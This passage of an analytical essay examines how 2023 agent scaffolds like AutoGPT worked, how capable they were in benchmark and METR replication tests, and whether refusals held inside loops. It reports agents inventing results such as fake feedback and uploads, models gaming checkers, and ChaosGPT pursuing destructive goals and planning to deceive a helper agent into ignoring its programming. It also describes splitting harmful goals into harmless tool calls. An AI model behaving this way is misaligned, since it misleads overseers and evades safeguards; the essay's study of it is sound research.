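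The list of commands also limited what the agent could do. GPT-4 could write "transfer the money" in the command slot, but if the code had no function of that name, no transfer took place. In a version from the same spring, the prompt included the commands for controlling the operating system only if the user had allowed them in the settings.

### From a reply to an action

One cycle of AutoGPT goes as follows:

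```
repeat:
    memories = stored entries closest in meaning to the latest messages
    reply    = model(standard prompt, date, memories, recent messages,
                     "choose the next command")
    command  = read the command slot of reply
    if continuous mode is off:
        show command and wait for the user
    result   = run command
    add reply and result to the recent messages and to the store
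```

The code had to fit all of this into the limited number of tokens an OpenAI model can handle at once. Tokens are short chunks of characters that average about three quarters of an English word. The spring 2023 code set aside 1,000 tokens for the reply. It looked up the ten stored entries most relevant to the last nine messages, and dropped entries if they took up too much room. It then filled the remaining space with recent messages, starting from the newest, until the next one would not fit. Older messages reached the model only if the memory search retrieved them.

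This was an improvement on the project's first weeks, when GPT-4 had to manage its own memory with commands to save, overwrite or delete notes. By April the code stored every reply and result automatically. But a vector store was more than the amount of material required. Xiao (2023), in *Auto-GPT Unmasked*, a critique from the AI company Jina AI, calculated that a run would rarely produce more than a few thousand entries, which a computer can compare one by one in under a second, while each call to GPT-4 took about ten seconds. Latent Space wondered why everybody was using Pinecone, a commercial vector database, "to store like 10 things".

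The program could not always read the command, because GPT-4 sometimes departed from the template. Packt's book describes "many errors" from the model changing the expected syntax, before a later feature simplified how commands passed between model and program. AutoGPT's code first tried simple repairs, such as removing tabs and discarding everything outside the outermost brackets. If these failed, it sent the broken text to a GPT model with a request to fix it. If that failed too, the main model got an error message and another turn. In LangChain's version of AutoGPT, the program responds to a command that is not on the list with a message telling the model to consult the list. Because errors were added to the next prompt instead of stopping the program, the model could try something else.

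### The user's yes or no

When AutoGPT asked for approval, it displayed the command and its details and waited. In the version that Xiao shows, the user could type "y" to allow the command, "n" to quit, or "y -" followed by a number to allow that many commands in a row. If the user typed anything else, AutoGPT did not run the command and passed the text to the model as human feedback.

On every cycle, the code sent GPT-4 the same stock sentence about choosing the next command as the user message. GPT-4 never received the person's "y" as a message. The person now decided whether the model's reply was executed, and could also add a remark when something looked wrong.

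Continuous mode let AutoGPT run commands without asking the user to approve them. A user turned it on by adding `--continuous` when starting the program, and a single condition in the code then skipped the approval question. The prompt, the commands and the memory all worked as before. In AutoGPT's README, the developers advised against using the mode, calling it "potentially dangerous" and warning that the AI might run forever or do things the user would not normally authorise. For tasks that needed high security, they recommended running the program on a virtual machine, a simulated computer isolated from the real one. A user could stop a continuous run by pressing Ctrl+C, or limit the number of cycles beforehand. AutoGPT's later documentation calls this command-line interface "legacy" but still lists the continuous option.

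The timing of human approval matters as much as whether there is any. LangChain's version of AutoGPT requests human input only if the programmer has added a feedback function. It does so after running the command, so the user can prevent the next action but not the one shown on the screen.

### A worked example

Suppose a user names an agent ShopGPT and gives it two goals, to compare electric kettles under £40 and to save a report recommending one. The example is invented, but the commands come from the 18 April prompt.

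In the first cycle the model receives the standard prompt with these goals and no memories. It might reply:

```
{
  "thoughts": {
    "text": "I need to know which kettles sell for under £40.",
    "reasoning": "I have no current prices.",
    "plan": "- search\n- read a review\n- save the report",
    "criticism": "Older reviews may give old prices.",
    "speak": "I will look for kettles."
  },
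  "command": {
    "name": "google",
    "args": {"input": "best electric kettles under £40"}
  }
}
```

At this point nothing has happened outside the model. The code reads the word "google" and the search phrase, displays them, and waits. When the user types "y", a Python function sends the phrase to the search engine and gets back a list of links. The code adds the model's reply and the links to the message history and stores a copy of both.

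In the second cycle, the model receives the same prompt, followed by its earlier reply and the links. It replies with the command `browse_website`, the address of one of the listed reviews, and a question about the price, capacity and boiling time of each kettle. After the user types "y" again, the code downloads the page and has GPT-3.5 summarise the parts relevant to the question. The code adds the summary to the history, so the main model works from that rather than the review itself.

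In the third cycle the model receives the summary and chooses `write_to_file`, with a file name and the complete text of the report. The code saves that text unchanged. It does not check the report's prices against the summary, and it would also save details of a kettle the model had made up. The user can catch such a mistake by reading the report before approving it. If the user types "add how noisy they are" instead of "y", the code saves nothing, and in the next cycle the model receives the remark and will probably look for another review.

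If the user approves the report, the model finds in the fourth cycle that it has already issued a command to save the report. It chooses `task_complete` and gives a reason, and the program shuts down. The model also decides that the goals have been met. The code does not check whether the report is good, or even whether it is about kettles.

LangChain's documentation includes the log of a real run of its own version of AutoGPT, using the San Francisco weather objective from the BabyAGI guide. In the first of three cycles, the model searched for current conditions, and its output gave the reason that they were not in its short-term memory. It then saved a file with forecasts for four parts of the day, beginning with 53 degrees and a 1% chance of rain in the morning. In the last cycle, it output that it was finished. Given the same objective, BabyAGI without tools produced made-up temperatures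 and never got to the report. The two runs probably used different OpenAI models, so this is not a clean comparison of the loops. Still, the BabyAGI script gave its model no way to look anything up, and this would have been true of a better model too.

### What a run cost

OpenAI charged for every token in both directions, and AutoGPT sent the standard prompt and much of the history again on every cycle. Xiao worked out the cost in April 2023 from OpenAI's prices for the version of GPT-4 that could handle 8,000 tokens, which were $0.03 per thousand tokens of prompt and $0.06 per thousand tokens of reply. He assumed that each step filled the whole space, with 80% for the prompt and 20% for the reply:

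- Prompt: 6,400 tokens × $0.03 per thousand = $0.192
- Reply: 1,600 tokens × $0.06 per thousand = $0.096
- One step: $0.288
- Fifty steps, which Xiao considered a common average for a small task: $14.40

The arithmetic is right, but the assumption makes the result closer to a maximum than to a typical cost. A reply of 1,600 tokens is about 1,200 words, and most AutoGPT replies were a few short sentences and a command. The prompt also puts short-term memory at about 4,000 words, which suggests that the program worked with a smaller limit. With 4,000 tokens per call, including 1,000 for the reply, a step on GPT-4 costs at most $0.15 and fifty steps cost $7.50. The developers estimate in the README that a full day of development could cost as much as $20, which would pay for only 69 steps at Xiao's estimate.

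Some runs cost even less because they did not use GPT-4 for every step. In at least one version from that spring, the main loop called the model that the user had set as the "fast" one, and according to a programmer's comment in the code, this fixed it to GPT-3.5. People who thought GPT-4 was running a business may have been watching GPT-3.5, its weaker and cheaper predecessor.

Xiao's other complaint about cost was that AutoGPT could not save a successful series of steps and run it again with one word changed. If finding a Christmas recipe cost $14.40, finding a Thanksgiving one would cost the same again, and the complaint holds whatever the exact figure. A programmer would have kept the first solution as a function. Nakajima's BabyAGI 2 of 2024 does something similar. According to Belcic and Stryker, it keeps functions in a database, where the agent can load, run and update them.

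### Earlier designs

Most of the parts already existed. The cycle of thinking, acting and reading the result follows ReAct, a prompting pattern that Shunyu Yao and colleagues published in 2022. In ReAct, the model writes a thought and then an action, the scaffold carries out the action and adds an observation to the text, and the model continues from there. In the ReAct experiments, models did better this way than when they chose actions without writing thoughts. LangChain turned the pattern into ready-made agents for programmers, and the web search agent inside BabyAGI is one of these. AutoGPT's template, with its thoughts followed by a command, serves the same purpose as ReAct's. Latent Space also lists earlier demonstrations of models using a web browser, including one from 2021 in which GPT-3 bought a pair of AirPods. The Alignment Research Center had run GPT-4 in a simple loop before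 its release. In Latent Space's view, planning set the 2023 programs apart, because the model divided a broad goal into tasks, put them in order and criticised its own progress, while earlier agents had mostly worked on one question or errand at a time.

### What came from the code

The model's weights, the numbers fixed in training that determine how it replies to a prompt, were the same whether a person or AutoGPT sent the prompt. AutoGPT's code gave the model memory, carried out its actions and prompted it repeatedly, including the user's goal in every prompt to keep the model working toward it.

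The model chose the command, worded the search, wrote the report and decided when to stop, and the code could not check whether those choices were good. Richards and Nakajima could add a tool or a larger memory in an afternoon, but they had no comparable way to improve the model's judgement about what to do next.

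## How capable were the agents, and how much depended on the model?

In the spring of 2023, AutoGPT and BabyAGI could start almost any task but finished very few properly. Avram Piltch, a technology editor, spent a couple of weeks with both programs and wrote in Tom's Hardware's *Auto-GPT and BabyAGI Are AI's New Hotness, But They Suck Right Now* that he could not find "a single practical use case where they do a good job".

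### Hands-on tests in spring 2023

Piltch's most successful AutoGPT session produced a website. He invented a web design company called Geek-in-Chief Designs and asked for a home page, a contact page and a privacy policy saying that the company did not collect or sell user data. He also listed stopping as a goal so that the program would end. After about 45 minutes and dozens of steps, he had three HTML files. The home page praised a team of experienced developers who did not exist. Contrary to his request, the privacy policy said that the company might collect several types of personal information, including names and addresses.

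AutoGPT only asked for permission to continue, while a human designer would have come back with questions about the company, as Piltch pointed out. The standard prompt probably contributed to this, since it told GPT-4 on every cycle that it would get no help from the user. AutoGPT users could step in before the end by typing a remark instead of "y", as a reader noted in the comments after Piltch complained that the user had no chance to do so. But to use that option, Piltch would have had to spot one false sentence while approving dozens of steps.

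Piltch's second request was for a Windows 11 tutorial. AutoGPT wrote a draft, then proposed testing it on a sample group of users. Piltch wondered how it would find any, and approved the step to see. About ten seconds later, the program reported that it had refined the tutorial "based on the feedback received". The text had hardly changed. It put the Start button in the left corner of the screen, although Windows 11 centres it by default, and it confused the Start menu with a separate program called Start11. In the website session, AutoGPT had similarly reported uploading the files to a server, but Piltch had given it no server login, and as far as he knew it had no upload function.

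Piltch asked BabyAGI for five Windows 11 how-to articles. Its articles were slightly more detailed and accurate than AutoGPT's, but it had more trouble finishing. It listed five topics and wrote the first article, then replaced the whole list and started again at number one, sometimes with a topic it had covered two steps earlier. It kept going until he pressed Ctrl+C. For its default objective, solving world hunger, it gave itself tasks such as working with governments and setting up food banks, which a script on a home computer cannot do.

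Piltch was only one tester, and the software was a few weeks old and changing daily, but his experience was common. Other early users described agents that went off on tangents or repeatedly issued the "do nothing" command. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, wrote in its newsletter that such agents struggled with long-term planning and repeated their mistakes. Some users found AutoGPT quicker for market research, although GPT-4 could mostly do that job without a loop.

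Piltch blamed the agents' limitations on the models, which were only part of the cause. He wrote that AutoGPT only chained together answers from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so the agents would improve when the models did.

### What caused the failures

Agents got stuck because a language model that receives nearly the same prompt tends to produce nearly the same reply. If GPT-4 misread the cause of an error, it chose the same command or a close variant, and the next prompt contained two failed attempts to continue from. The memory search could make this worse, because the stored entries most similar to a failure were other failures. Sequoia Capital's *Agents on the Brain*, an investor's account of the field, adds that the agents had little feedback from outside and did not reconsider their approach when they needed to. A programmer can add code that halts the run after repeated commands, but that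 code doesn't find the command that would have worked.

The agents drifted because their plans were easy to overwrite. BabyAGI revised its task list in every round. Writing an article about the Start menu suggests further articles about Windows, so the list Piltch asked for kept changing. AutoGPT's fixed goals helped, but its plan for reaching them was in the model's earlier replies, which could drop out of the prompt during a long run.

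The invented results came from a gap between what GPT-4 wrote and what the code did. After GPT-4 wrote in its thoughts that it would gather feedback, the next prompt contained a history in which feedback was being gathered, and a natural way to continue that text was to say the feedback had arrived. This is probably what happened with Piltch's tutorial.

BabyAGI's prompts left out the results of earlier tasks, so it lost track of finished work. It could write the same tutorial twice or refer to one it had no copy of.

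These errors add up over a long run. Suppose each step goes right with probability p, the steps are independent, and one wrong step ruins the job. The chance of finishing n steps is then pⁿ. At 95% per step, an agent finishes a fifty-step job about 8% of the time, and at 99% about 61% of the time. The formula underestimates the chance of success because agents recover from some mistakes. But it helps explain why a model that seemed dependable in a chat seemed unreliable in a loop. In a chat, the user can correct a wrong answer before it affects the next one.

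By the same formula, a small improvement in accuracy per step lets an agent complete much longer tasks. An agent that gets 95% of its steps right has an even chance of completing 13 or 14 in a row. At 99% it has an even chance of completing 69, and at 99.9% it has an even chance of completing 693.

### The same loop with different models

In *Auto-GPT for Online Decision Making* (June 2023), Yang, Yue and He tested how much the model mattered by running several models in an adapted version of AutoGPT. They gave the program each task as its goal and turned each possible action into a command.

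The first set of tasks came from WebShop, a simulated online shop with 1.18 million products copied from Amazon. The agent received a request, such as one for a folding storage box in faux leather measuring 60 by 40 by 40 centimetres, and had to search, click, choose options and buy. It succeeded only if the product, its attributes, the chosen options and the price all matched the request. Because GPT-4 was expensive, the researchers used just 50 requests. The second set was 134 household chores, such as heating a mug and putting it on the countertop, in ALFWorld, a simulated home that the agent explores through text.

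For comparison they included small models that other researchers had trained specifically for each environment by having them imitate demonstrations. These are the success rates:

| Model | WebShop | ALFWorld |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 in AutoGPT | 24% | 48.5% |
| Claude in AutoGPT | 14% | 8.2% |
| GPT-3.5 in AutoGPT | 12% | 7.5% |
| Vicuna in AutoGPT | 0% | 0% |
| Imitation model, no AutoGPT | 22.7% | 30.6% |

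Vicuna, a small open model, scored zero on the shopping task because it could not format its replies as required, so the loop had nothing to carry out. In ALFWorld, GPT-4 succeeded more than six times as often as GPT-3.5 in the same loop. Yang and colleagues noticed that GPT-3.5 and Claude struggled with details missing from an instruction, such as how to heat a mug. AutoGPT did not always use GPT-4 for its main loop, so some hobbyists may have judged GPT-4 too harshly.

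GPT-4 effectively tied with the imitation model on WebShop. It bought the right item in 12 of 50 runs, against an average of slightly more than 11 for the imitation model, though GPT-4 had only 20 steps per request and the imitation model had 100. GPT-4 bought the wrong item in another 22 runs, and GPT-3.5 got 37 of its 43 purchases wrong. With a real credit card and no approval step, an agent like this would have spent its owner's money on most shopping trips, usually on the wrong item, though it was far from being able to do anything catastrophic.

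The researchers also tried adding suggestions to the prompt before each decision. These were one or more actions that the imitation model would have taken, and the prompt told the agent to treat them as a reference and judge for itself. In the shop, GPT-4's success rate rose from 24% to 30% with one suggestion and 32% with five, while GPT-3.5's rose from 12% to 20% and 23%. When the suggestions were random, GPT-3.5's rate fell to 6%. In ALFWorld, the imitation model's suggestions raised GPT-4's rate only from 48.5% to 51.5%, and GPT-3.5's dropped to 3%.

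The rise from 24% to 32% amounts to four more correct purchases out of 50 requests, so it is weak evidence. Still, the experiment shows that code outside the model could move the results in either direction. In a smaller finding that also showed this, AutoGPT did poorly when the prompt only described the commands and much better when it included one to three examples of their use.

### The same model in different loops

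Better evidence about the loop comes from the video game Minecraft. In *Voyager* (May 2023), Wang, Xie and colleagues presented an agent that plays the game by having GPT-4 write small programs. They compared it with AutoGPT, whose method they rebuilt because Richards's code had no way to play Minecraft. In the rebuilt version, GPT-4 divided a goal into subgoals and pursued them in a loop, and each prompt included the state of the game and any error messages. Both agents ran on the March 2023 version of GPT-4.

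Voyager's scaffold had three parts that the AutoGPT version lacked:

- GPT-4 proposed each new task to suit what the agent already had and could do, such as collecting sand rather than iron in a desert.
- A separate call to GPT-4 checked whether the task had succeeded and, if not, suggested what to change.
- The code saved each program that worked in a library, where later tasks could find it and build on it.

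Minecraft players advance from wooden tools to stone, iron and diamond ones. The researchers ran each agent three times, with a limit of 160 rounds of prompting, and counted the average number of rounds to each kind of tool:

| Scaffold around GPT-4 | Wood | Stone | Iron | Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoGPT's method | 92 | 94 | 135 | never |
| Voyager without its library | 7 | 9 | 29 | never |
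| Voyager | 6 | 11 | 21 | 102, in one run of three |

They then put the agents in a new world with no items and asked for four items they had not made before, including a compass and a golden sword. Each agent had three attempts per item and 50 rounds per attempt. AutoGPT's method failed all 12 attempts, and Voyager succeeded in all 12. With access to Voyager's library, the AutoGPT version succeeded in 4. Voyager without the library still succeeded in 11, so much of its advantage must have come from the checking and the choice of tasks.

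Voyager's check for success, which AutoGPT's code lacked, mattered more than the other kinds of feedback tested. Without it, Voyager discovered 73% fewer different items.

Wang and colleagues were comparing their own system, Voyager, with a version of AutoGPT that they had also written, and Minecraft suits this kind of scaffold because it gives clear feedback. A message in the game can show that a player needs two more planks, and the inventory shows whether a tool exists. An agent that writes a bad privacy policy for a web page gets no such feedback. The model also mattered. Voyager found 5.7 times as many items when GPT-4 wrote its programs as when GPT-3.5 did.

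*GAIA* (Mialon, Fourrier and colleagues, November 2023) tested AutoGPT itself, running on GPT-4, on a broader set of tasks. It has 466 questions that are simple for people but take several steps, such as finding how many patients enrolled in a certain clinical trial according to a US government website. Every question has one short answer, so a program can mark it. Level 1 questions take at most about five steps and one tool, level 2 questions take roughly five to ten steps and a mix of tools, and level 3 questions can take any number of steps. People needed between 6 and 17 minutes per question and got 92% right. One of the researchers worked at AutoGPT, so the study was unlikely to be biased against it.

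Mialon and colleagues kept the answers to 300 of the questions private. *MMAC-Copilot* (2024), which introduced a later agent, collected these scores on the private questions, in percent:

| System | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 alone | 9.7 | 1.9 | 0 | 4.0 |
| AutoGPT with GPT-4 | 15.1 | 0.6 | 0 | 5.0 |
| GPT-4 Turbo alone | 9.7 | 6.9 | 0 | 6.7 |
| GPT-4 with plugins that a person chose | 30.3 | 9.7 | 0 | 14.6 |
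| FRIDAY with GPT-4 | 40.9 | 20.1 | 6.1 | 24.3 |
| People | 93.9 | 91.8 | 87.3 | 91.0 |

AutoGPT, which could search, browse and write files, answered 15 of the 300 questions, while GPT-4 without any loop answered 12. On level 2, where an agent ought to have the advantage, AutoGPT did slightly worse than GPT-4 alone. When a person picked suitable plugins for each question, GPT-4 did almost three times as well as AutoGPT, which suggests that choosing the right tool was a large part of the difficulty.

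FRIDAY, a scaffold from 2024 that used a version of GPT-4, correctly answered nearly five times as many questions as AutoGPT. FRIDAY's version of GPT-4 may have been newer, but that probably explains only a little of the gap, since the newer GPT-4 Turbo scored just 6.7% by itself. AutoGPT had therefore left much of GPT-4's ability unused. Even with a better loop, GPT-4 was still not dependable. FRIDAY failed three quarters of the questions, which people nearly always answered correctly, and solved almost none of the hardest ones.

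### METR's test of four simple agents

In December 2023 METR (formerly ARC Evals), the non-profit whose staff had tested GPT-4 for autonomous replication before its release, published the most direct evidence on whether agents like these could do serious harm. For *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*, Kinniment, Sato and colleagues (2023) built four agents with a loop similar to AutoGPT's, without using its code, and ran them on a virtual machine. Three used GPT-4, one of them in a pre-release version, and the fourth used Anthropic's Claude. All but the simplest could browse the web and delegate work to copies of themselves.

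The researchers defined autonomous replication and adaptation as a system's combined ability to make money, use money or other resources to get more computing power, install and improve itself on new machines, and change its approach when a strategy fails. They chose 12 tasks they considered easier, reasoning that an agent able to survive by itself in the real world would solve most or all of them. Each agent tried each task once. A human overseer approved actions that could affect other people. Because the test measured ability, the overseer also overrode the models' refusals.

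Nine of the 48 runs succeeded and three more succeeded in part. All four agents found a password in a set of files, two made a phone call through an online service, two looked up an election figure on Wikipedia, and one listed the BBC's most-read articles. No agent completed any of the other eight tasks:

- setting up a Bitcoin wallet
- counting the dogs in a picture
- finding two new employees of a company and their email addresses
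- installing an open-source language model on a rented server
- writing a new language model agent
- making the agent restart automatically if it stopped
- obtaining a student's university password through a phishing email (the student had consented, and the overseers intercepted the emails)
- retraining a small language model to handle longer texts

Errors accumulated during the phishing attempt, which lasted for more than a hundred actions. A GPT-4 agent handed the research to a copy of itself without mentioning the student's university, so the copy researched a different person with the same name. The agent then wrote a personalised email based on the wrong person's interests. It tried to imitate the university's login page from a written summary instead of copying the page, and the result was unconvincing. It then tried to rent web space with a made-up email address, although it had a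 real one, and repeatedly clicked the wrong part of a form.

Kinniment and colleagues found that the agents could do many of the individual steps competently, including writing code for a task, navigating websites and recovering from some errors, especially when the error message was informative. But one agent got stuck in a repetitive loop in more than half of the tasks it failed. To make the runs reproducible, the researchers had set the models' randomness to zero, which may have made loops more likely. Agents also invented results, including the names and email addresses of the supposed new employees, and attributed a failure to their login details when the cause was missing software.

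Some failures came from the agents' poor grasp of their own situation. Agents delegated tasks to new copies of themselves without passing on the passwords, although a new copy starts with an empty history and knows only what its instructions contain. In the restart task, the Claude agent tested its work by shutting down a program that stood in for its own scaffold. If the real scaffold had been running on that machine, the agent would have switched itself off.

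These results also weaken the idea that short memory was the main problem. Two of the GPT-4 agents got stuck even though they could take in about 32,000 tokens at once, and so did the Claude agent, which could take in 100,000. AutoGPT could normally take in far less in the spring of 2023.

The researchers judged their agents "far from capable" of replicating, and thought it highly unlikely that casual users of these models could come close without fine-tuning them. This supports the claim that GPT-4 was too weak to do serious harm on its own. The evidence is considerably better than what OpenAI had when it released GPT-4, because it covers the released model and describes how each run failed. But the researchers tested the agents on only 12 tasks, once each, and a determined group might have built a better scaffold.

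Kinniment and colleagues said their tests gave no good assurance about the next generation of models, meaning roughly a hundredfold increase in effective computing power, unless somebody also tested those models during training. They also expected that fine-tuning could produce much more competent agents, even if its purpose had nothing to do with replication. A possible example was the released GPT-4, which completed a few more tasks than the pre-release version. According to OpenAI, the difference between the two was training to make the model more helpful and harmless.

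### Later models in simple loops

METR went on to develop a measure that makes it possible to compare GPT-4 with its successors. The time horizon of a model is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert needs, that the model completes with a given probability, usually 50%. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, skilled professionals first do the tasks against the clock. The model then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a curve to the results. In simplified form the curve is:

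```
chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^b)
```

Here t is the time a person needs, b is how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the time horizon. When t equals h, the chance of success is one half. The horizon measures how difficult the tasks are, not how long the agent works, since agents are usually several times faster than people at the tasks they complete.

GPT-4's horizon was a few minutes, which fits the GAIA results, where it rarely gave correct answers to questions that took people at least six minutes. GPT-5, released in August 2025, had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. By May 2026 the best models were too capable for the test, and METR warned that its figures above 16 hours were unreliable. In November it published results on a new set of much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information,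 reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week. A 40-hour horizon would be several hundred times GPT-4's.

The exact multiple means little, because equal multiples of the time horizon don't represent equal gains in ability. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed the results of 26 models on 228 tasks and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks were almost equally difficult for AI models. Raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. GPT-4 was at the low end of the range where difficulty barely changed, so modest improvements in its successors raised the horizon a lot at first, and later increases required larger improvements.

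The human times are uncertain too. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) estimates that a systematic error in these times as large as the normal variation between people would shift a horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A 40-hour horizon could then be anywhere from 17 to 92 hours. The growth rate hardly changed in the same analysis, and even a 17-hour horizon reflects a different kind of ability from GPT-4's.

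Most of this growth happened in familiar kinds of loops. The scaffolds METR chooses from still include ReAct, the 2022 pattern that AutoGPT's loop resembled. GAIA scores also suggest that the model mattered more than the scaffold. According to *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), OpenAI's GPT-4.1 of April 2025 answered 50.3% of the questions correctly in one general-purpose scaffold and 49.7% in another. Claude Opus 4, with reasoning set to high, reached 64.8%. The GPT-4.1 runs in the cheaper scaffold cost $74 for 165 questions, or about 45 cents each.

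These scores are not strictly comparable with AutoGPT's 5%, because the later models answered the 165 questions whose answers were public, and some of those answers may have been in their training data. But contamination would have to be enormous to explain a tenfold difference. The two scaffolds also scored nearly the same, which suggests that once a loop is reasonably well built, the score depends mostly on the model.

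The models improved partly because developers changed how they trained them. GPT-4 had been trained to predict text and then to write single replies that people rated highly. Neither stage rewarded it for finishing a fifty-step job. In 2025 developers widely adopted reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards, in which a model attempts a problem, a program checks the outcome, and the training strengthens whatever led to success. Willison (2025) quotes Andrej Karpathy, whose tweet had made AutoGPT famous, as saying that models trained this way on mathematics and code puzzles learned to break problems into steps and to go back and forth until they had worked things out, without being shown how. Raschka, in *The State Of LLMs 2025*, dates the turning point for outsiders to January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek published its paper on the model R1.

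Such training would help with AutoGPT's failures because a model earns no reward for repeating a failing command or for announcing a success that the checker can't confirm. But a model can also learn to fool the checker, which is another way of inventing results, so METR's staff review suspicious runs by hand. Web pages were a separate obstacle. The agents of 2023 mostly worked from a page's code or text and often got lost in it, while later agents could also use an image of the page.

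*METR Time Horizons*, a post from early 2026, estimates that time horizons were growing about tenfold a year, compared with about threefold before 2024. It attributes much of this speed-up to reinforcement learning and predicts that growth will slow in 2026 or 2027, once this training takes up a large share of developers' computing budgets. The slowdown had not arrived by November 2026. Faisal gives a doubling time of 3.6 months, which is still tenfold a year.

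Some programmers give more of the credit to scaffolds. *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* argues that much of the practical improvement between April and December 2025 came from Claude Code and Codex, programs in which Anthropic's and OpenAI's models read, edit and run a programmer's files. It also complains that METR did not test them, though METR now lists both among its possible scaffolds. The argument is plausible for everyday programming, where access to the right files matters a lot. But developers had begun training models for this kind of work by then, so a good scaffold in 2025 drew on abilities that GPT-4 lacked. None of these studies ran the March 2023 version of GPT-4 in a 2025 scaffold, which would be the cleanest test.

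The available evidence suggests that AutoGPT did so much worse than other GPT-4 agents because of its loop, and that limitations in GPT-4 itself caused all of these agents to fail at long tasks.

Poor judgement has lasted longer than the agents' other weaknesses from 2023. METR's November 2026 tests included tasks that call for judgement, and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) summarises the results. Models designed new AI evaluations, but METR's staff considered none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Programs can't easily check such work, so the training that improved coding and mathematics helps less with it. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) also warn in the title of their report on these tests, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that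 the capabilities are getting harder to measure.

### How long weakness served as protection

GPT-4's weakness as an agent protected against the worst outcomes. METR's agents had more memory than AutoGPT and were built by experienced people, but they could not set up a Bitcoin wallet. An AutoGPT user who left the program running overnight in continuous mode risked a large bill from OpenAI, a wrong purchase or a false statement on a website, but not an agent that could keep itself running on other people's computers.

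The protection provided by the agents' limited ability wore off over roughly two to three years. The date is hard to pin down because METR's horizons come from tidy software tasks with clear criteria for success, while replication would also require an agent to earn money, open accounts and cope with people who try to stop it. METR has found that agents do worse on messier work. Still, most of the 12 tasks from 2023 were jobs that a skilled person could do in minutes or hours, and by August 2025 GPT-5 was completing about half of the software tasks that take an expert two hours. By the end of 2026 the best models could do a week's work. A developer who argues that a current model is safe because it would get stuck in a loop needs new tests, because the 2023 results can't support that claim.

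AutoGPT users chose the model in the program's settings, so the same scaffold could become a more capable agent as soon as OpenAI offered a stronger model through its API.

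## Did the chat model's safeguards still work inside the loop?

The model that AutoGPT's users ran had OpenAI's refusal training, but that training didn't determine what the scaffold did with a refusal. Within a week of Richards's demonstration, an anonymous user ran a crude public test of this by giving AutoGPT openly murderous goals.

### ChaosGPT

A user set up a modified copy of AutoGPT, named it ChaosGPT and posted a video of the session on YouTube. The program's assigned character was a "destructive, power-hungry, manipulative AI", according to The Decoder's *ChaosGPT is the first public attempt to destroy humanity with AI*. Fox News lists the five goals the user set: wiping out humanity, ruling the world, spreading chaos, controlling people through manipulation, and living forever. ChaosGPT ran in continuous mode, so it carried out commands without human approval.

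The model did not refuse. Vice's *Someone Asked an Autonomous AI to ‘Destroy Humanity’* describes how it first searched Google for the most destructive weapons available to humans. A news article led it to the Tsar Bomba, a nuclear bomb the Soviet Union tested in 1961. It then decided to tweet about the bomb to attract followers interested in such weapons. Know Your Meme dates the account's first tweet to 5 April 2023. Another tweet called human beings "among the most destructive and selfish creatures in existence" and announced a commitment to eliminating them.

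The Decoder adds that the program's plan to end humanity included manipulating people, but only within the law. This restriction probably came from AutoGPT's standard prompt that spring, which called for simple strategies with no legal complications.

ChaosGPT also started a second agent, running on GPT-3.5, to do more research on deadly weapons. The second agent replied that it was focused only on peace. The main model then wrote a plan to deceive it and tell it to ignore its programming. The plan failed, and ChaosGPT went back to searching Google by itself. The video ended without any further result. When Vice's article appeared, ChaosGPT had posted two tweets to an account with 19 followers. The video got more than 119,000 views in a week.

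The second agent kept refusing under pressure, but its refusal stopped only that agent. The scaffold included the refusal in the next prompt like any other result.

The Decoder reports that the main loop ran on GPT-3.5 too, although many people associated AutoGPT with GPT-4. If that is right, the same model refused in one role and went along with the plan in the other. This may be partly due to chance, but the prompts were also very different. The main model received a villain's character, five goals, a list of commands and a template to fill in, while the second agent probably received a short, plain request.

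### Nakajima's paperclips

In a milder experiment, Nakajima told his agent to make paperclips. This was a reference to a thought experiment in which an AI built to make paperclips uses up all the Earth's resources and causes a mass extinction as a side effect. Nakajima reported that his agent began by producing security measures.

GPT-4 had added some caution without being asked, but it had not refused the goal, because there is nothing wrong with making paperclips. OpenAI's training may have encouraged this caution, or the paperclip story may appear so often in writing about AI that a model given this goal tends to continue with text about safety. In either case, a list of security measures protects nobody unless code enforces it, and BabyAGI had no such code. It only stored the list with its other results.

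The single case of ChaosGPT is enough to refute the claim that trained refusals will keep a loop from pursuing an openly murderous goal. It doesn't show that GPT would have helped with a real attack. Looking up a famous bomb is innocuous, and the tweets were unpleasant but hardly dangerous, so the session never tested the refusals that matter most, such as those for working instructions to build a weapon.

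Neither anecdote shows how often a model in a loop refuses. Both came from people who chose what to publish, and someone whose agent refused in the first cycle would have had little to publish. Nakajima was presenting his own program, and the ChaosGPT user was making an entertaining video.

### Why a refusal may not stop a loop

A harmful request in a chat usually arrives on its own. AutoGPT put its goals inside a long standard prompt about commands and formats, followed by a stock message telling the model to choose the next command. A web search is an easy way to answer that message, and it looks harmless whatever the goals are.

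AutoGPT's reply format also left the model little room to refuse. The closest commands to a refusal were doing nothing and declaring the task complete. If the model had written an ordinary refusal, the code would have found no command in it, treated it as a formatting error and given the model another turn. The model could also express misgivings in the field for its thoughts and still issue a harmful command, which the code would run. BabyAGI would have stored a refusal as the task's result and moved on to the next task.

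Dividing a goal into steps can hide the goal from some model calls more than others. AutoGPT repeated the user's goals in every prompt to the main model, so that model could always connect a search to its purpose. A helper agent received only what the main model wrote to it. ChaosGPT's helper had an obvious reason to refuse research on deadly weapons, but it would have had no reason to refuse to summarise an article about a company's staff, whatever the user's goal was. *Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026) cites an experiment in which attackers combined individually harmless tool calls into harmful sequences and succeeded more than 90% of the time.

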